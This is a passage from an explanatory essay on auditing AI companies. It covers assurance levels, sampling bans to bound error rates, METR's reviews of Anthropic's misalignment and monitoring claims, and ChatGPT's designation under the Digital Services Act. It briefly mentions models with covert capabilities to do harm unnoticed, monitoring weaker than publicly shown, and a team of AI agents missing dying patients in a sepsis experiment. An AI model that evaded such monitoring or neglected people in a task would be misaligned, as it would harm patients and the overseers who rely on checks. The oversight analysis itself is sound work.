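| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
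| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some access to the model's internals; decision records; past incidents; staff interviews | Carelessness; gaps between policy and practice in the areas checked; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas not checked; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
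| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly tests one system and relies on what the company says about the rest. A typical conclusion might be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at this level. For that review, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report.

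AAL-2 is the first level that covers much of a company's conduct. Auditors compare written policies with staff interviews and decision records. They also confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. They could then conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular launch.

At AAL-3, auditors can inspect every activity, and they review major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is for cases where the people relying on an audit expect the company to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

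They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year and, at the earliest, AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The two highest levels would need heavy investment in new technology.

They mainly want to avoid an "abstraction error", in which auditors are right about the part of a company they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For instance, an auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled while a special version for one customer has much looser safeguards. Or each agent might pass its tests while a team of agents misses dying patients, as in the sepsis experiment.

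The proposal leaves gaps in how audits would cover deployment. It applies to developers of closed models but not to companies that only build on someone else's model, so the maker of the tenant's advice app would not be audited. Brundage and colleagues chose developers because better safety there improves many products at once, and they accept that risky uses need separate checks. Their summary of the records for AAL-2 also doesn't mention bans or appeals, so an auditor could complete a good AAL-2 audit without opening any ban files. Readers therefore need to know an audit's scope as well as its level.

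An audit's conclusions also need an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and using software to monitor the live product continuously. If the company makes a material change, the certificate should automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until someone has reviewed it. Under such a rule, the update that led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" would have suspended any certificate xAI held, if xAI had logged the update.

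### How many decisions to check

Nobody can recheck all 11.4 million bans that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, but an auditor could put an upper limit on the likely error rate by checking a fairly small random sample. If 1% of the bans were mistakes, the chance that 299 randomly chosen bans were all correct would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if an auditor checks 299 random bans and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

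To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor has to check about 2,995 bans, the solution to 0.999ⁿ = 0.05. This follows the same 3/n rule of thumb that applied to the advertised error rate for hospital notes. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of bans, so auditing a huge company doesn't take a much bigger sample than auditing a small one.

A bound of 1% may still be too loose, because 1% of 11.4 million is 114,000 accounts. Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans in that half-year, equal to 0.37% of the bans it made. If those reversals were correct, a sample of 2,995 bans should contain about 11 mistakes that Anthropic has already reversed, so an auditor could not support the 0.1% bound.

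A company with a good record can also fail the test. If its true error rate were 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 299 would contain at least one mistake 78% of the time. An auditor who finds exactly one mistake needs a sample of 473 to support the 1% bound. The auditor should choose the sample size and the rule for passing before seeing any files. Otherwise, a company that fails could keep asking for new samples until one happens to pass.

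A sample of banned accounts can't reveal abuse the company missed, because the sample excludes accounts that were never banned. In the earlier example of Companies A and B, an auditor could review every ban at both companies and still learn nothing about the 240 abusive accounts A missed or the 7,200 B missed.

The auditor therefore has to look at accounts that nobody flagged. Suppose each company has 10 million accounts it hasn't banned. The missed abusers make up 0.072% of those accounts at Company B and 0.0024% at Company A. A random sample of 2,995 accounts from Company B would contain about two abusive accounts on average, but has a 12% chance of containing none. A sample of 100,000 from each company would show the difference clearly, with about 72 abusive accounts from B and two from A, but reading that many people's conversations would be slow and very intrusive.

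Software can narrow the search. Suppose it scores every unbanned account at Company B for risk and puts 100,000 of them in a high-risk group, which contains 6,000 of the 7,200 abusers. People then review 1,000 accounts from this group and find about 60 abusers, which implies about 6,000 in the whole group. They also review 3,000 of the other 9.9 million accounts and most likely find no abusers. If so, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 9,900 of those accounts (0.1%) are abusive.

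The best estimate is then about 6,000 missed abusers, though the true number could be more than twice as high. An auditor still needs to review low-risk accounts, even though 3,000 reviews of them found no abusers, because they will include any abuse that the software being checked can't recognise.

This method still involves reading the conversations of people whom nobody suspects. Several precautions would reduce the intrusion:

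- Sample single conversations rather than a person's whole history, if the type of abuse allows it.
- Have software write summaries without names, as Clio does. Reviewers would open the original only if a summary looked worrying, apart from a few random ones to check the summaries.
- Keep the files on the company's machines, where reviewers can't copy them.
- Publish only totals, and state how much traffic was out of reach because of zero-retention contracts.

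Other industries have similar arrangements. Brundage and colleagues mention the "clean rooms" that companies use during mergers, in which selected people can study a rival's secrets without passing them on. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software from OpenMined that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

The list from which the auditor draws the sample must be complete too. Anthropic's first search for intrusions left out the test run that contained the fourth intrusion, so even a perfect review of the runs it covered would have missed it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search relied on an AI agent because there were so many records and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. An auditor can guard against such omissions by building the list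 from an independent source, such as billing records or logs of computer use, and by personally drawing the random sample.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic found the missing runs while preparing records for METR, the evaluation group, so an outside review can be useful before it begins. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the best evidence of what outsiders can do with private information.

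*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, so they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

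METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others concern whether the models are misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were.

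An argument based on a model's limited capabilities needs less support than the others, because if the model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters little whether training gave it good values or whether a monitor would catch it. METR found the rest of the evidence much weaker. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

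The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could therefore have reached the right conclusion about overall risk while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would become more serious later, because more capable models will make the monitoring more important.

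In May, METR (2026) had also judged the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report separately from its evidence. The report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, such as its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

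METR had far more access for its next reviews. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models in use on July 15 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The two versions of Anthropic's report also differed in emphasis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two"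 would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but only someone with both versions could see how close Anthropic's estimate was to two. An auditor could compare advertising with internal results in the same way.

The public saw little of the evidence behind these November findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The October review had one source and no redactions, while the November assessment had many sources and heavy redactions. An auditor with more access sees more secrets, which can leave the public with less to check.

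METR has also compared companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A company loses almost nothing from this statement, and readers learn whether the redactions left out anything important.

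These reviews are mostly about what models might do inside the companies that build them. Even the appendix on monitoring in Anthropic's August report concerns internal use. The reviews show that outsiders can find errors and overstatements once they have access, but METR hasn't yet used that access to publish an audit of how Anthropic vets customers, bans users or decides appeals.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

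The European Union already requires independent audits of the largest online services, which now include ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had a reported 159 million. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 designated services and says the newest three, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, must comply by January 2027.

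The Act requires these services to reduce the risks they pose to society, including risks to fundamental rights, children and public health, and to assess those risks each year. At least once a year, each company must pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its obligations, and must give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises. An auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, can't have recently sold the company other services related to the audit, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

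The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will respond to the recommendations or why it won't follow them. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information. The first audit is due within a year after the obligations start to apply, so the public may not see an audit of ChatGPT until early 2028.

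The Act also gives researchers a way to get data that isn't public. A national regulator vets those who want to study risks to society or the measures against them, and can then require a company to share the data. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. A company can object if sharing would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data.

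A separate rule gives researchers access to material that is already public on a service. This is useful for studying social media posts but much less so for chatbots, because most conversations are private. The vetted route therefore matters more for ChatGPT. A researcher could use it to ask, for example, how often ChatGPT gave risky answers about self-harm before and after a particular update. It isn't clear whether a regulator would approve that request, or in what form OpenAI would have to answer.

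The designation covers only ChatGPT, not Claude or the many apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The Act's rules also weren't written with chatbots in mind. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) had already examined how far they apply to ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) predicts that the Commission's supervision will have to settle many of the open questions over the coming months. Still, this is the first time a chatbot company has had to accept a yearly audit of how it runs its product and publish the result.

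### Objections to audits

Under the Digital Services Act, the company still picks and pays its auditor, as in most financial audits. An auditor who writes a harsh report may not get next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. In other fields, a common warning sign is a single client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, but it would be hard to stay below that threshold in an industry with so few leading developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress towards them by the end of 2026. For example, a public body could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors.

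Auditors can have ties to a company that aren't financial. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes unequivocally that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

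Gyges is right that METR has no authority to stop a company from acting, which is the main difference between METR and a bank supervisor. But METR is a useful critic with good access, and its reviews are hard to reconcile with the idea that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. It has twice said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, even when it agreed with the conclusion.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about audits too early. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If experts can't agree on what counts as good evidence, an audit mostly adds another opinion that readers can't judge without seeing the evidence.

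This objection is strong against auditing claims about loss of control but much weaker for deployment, where auditors can answer many of the questions without any new science. They can check whether a classifier ran on all traffic, whether a vetting file exists or whether a reviewer followed the guidelines. They can use the company's own policy as the standard, as long as it is specific enough to tell whether the company broke it. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy and set few rules on what it must contain, so auditors should criticise a policy with little substance even when the company has followed it.

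Companies can also choose a narrow scope for an audit and then advertise that they passed. People tend to think that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. Before the 737 MAX crashes, too much of the aircraft's certification depended on Boeing checking its own work. A bad audit of an AI company could be worse than none if it persuaded a hospital to stop doing its own tests.

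The best protection is to make an audit's limits hard to miss. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level of assurance and what it left out and why, including any access the company refused. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what was withheld, as financial auditors can. Regulators could also require any advertisement that mentions an audit to state the audit's scope and date.

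Secrecy is a harder problem, as METR's November assessment shows. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, and sometimes regulators, should get the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed as fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Audits of deployment should need fewer redactions than audits of research, because enforcement figures would do little to help a rival train a model.

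The leading companies can easily afford the fee. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost Anthropic about 0.006% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. The fee would be a much bigger burden for a small developer, which is one reason to require deeper audits only of the largest companies. Qualified auditors are also scarce. Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies they would audit, and an auditor with little capital might refuse the riskiest jobs for fear of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics as auditors and protecting auditors who work in good faith, as long as someone remains liable if things go wrong.

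### Voluntary, contractual and compulsory access

An auditor's power depends mostly on how they got access to the company.

| | Voluntary | Contractual | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR's reviews of Anthropic | A bank that has audit rights in its supply contract | Audits under the Digital Services Act |
| Who sets the scope | Mainly the company | The buyer and the seller | The law or a regulator |
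| Can the company withdraw? | Yes | Only by breaching or ending the contract | No |
| Who sees the results | The public, after any redactions | Usually only the customer | The regulator, and the public if the law requires it |
| Main weakness | Careless companies can refuse | Small customers have little bargaining power | New rules take years, and regulators have few staff |

The deepest access so far has been voluntary. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic and others have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A regulator would have struggled to get this much access so quickly. But companies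 that volunteer are probably more confident about their records than those that don't, so voluntary audits are least likely at the companies outsiders have most reason to worry about.

Buyers and insurers can use contracts to require audits of companies that wouldn't volunteer for them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before they buy AI services, especially for health and defence, and insurers could require them before offering cover. A large buyer can also ask for specific records, such as proof that the developer's filters were on for the buyer's account. The tenant with the eviction notice lacks that bargaining power and would benefit only if the app's maker, or AWS, shared what it learned.

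Only compulsory access lets auditors examine a company that refuses every request, or see the files of both sides of a resale deal. Examples include FTC subpoenas and the government evaluators that some members of Congress want to place inside AI companies. Compulsory access doesn't guarantee that the findings will be published, and an official working from a legal checklist may miss what an expert would notice. A law could combine compulsory access with expert review by setting the minimum scope and the publication rules, and leaving the technical work to accredited specialists.

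Audit rules could also require companies to keep the records auditors need. AWS and Anthropic normally delete customers' conversations after a limited time, which protects privacy but also destroys the evidence for many enforcement decisions. A company could keep a short record of each decision, with the rule, the reviewer's reasons and the outcome, for much longer than the conversation. For a small random sample of cases, it could also keep the conversation in sealed storage until an auditor had checked it.
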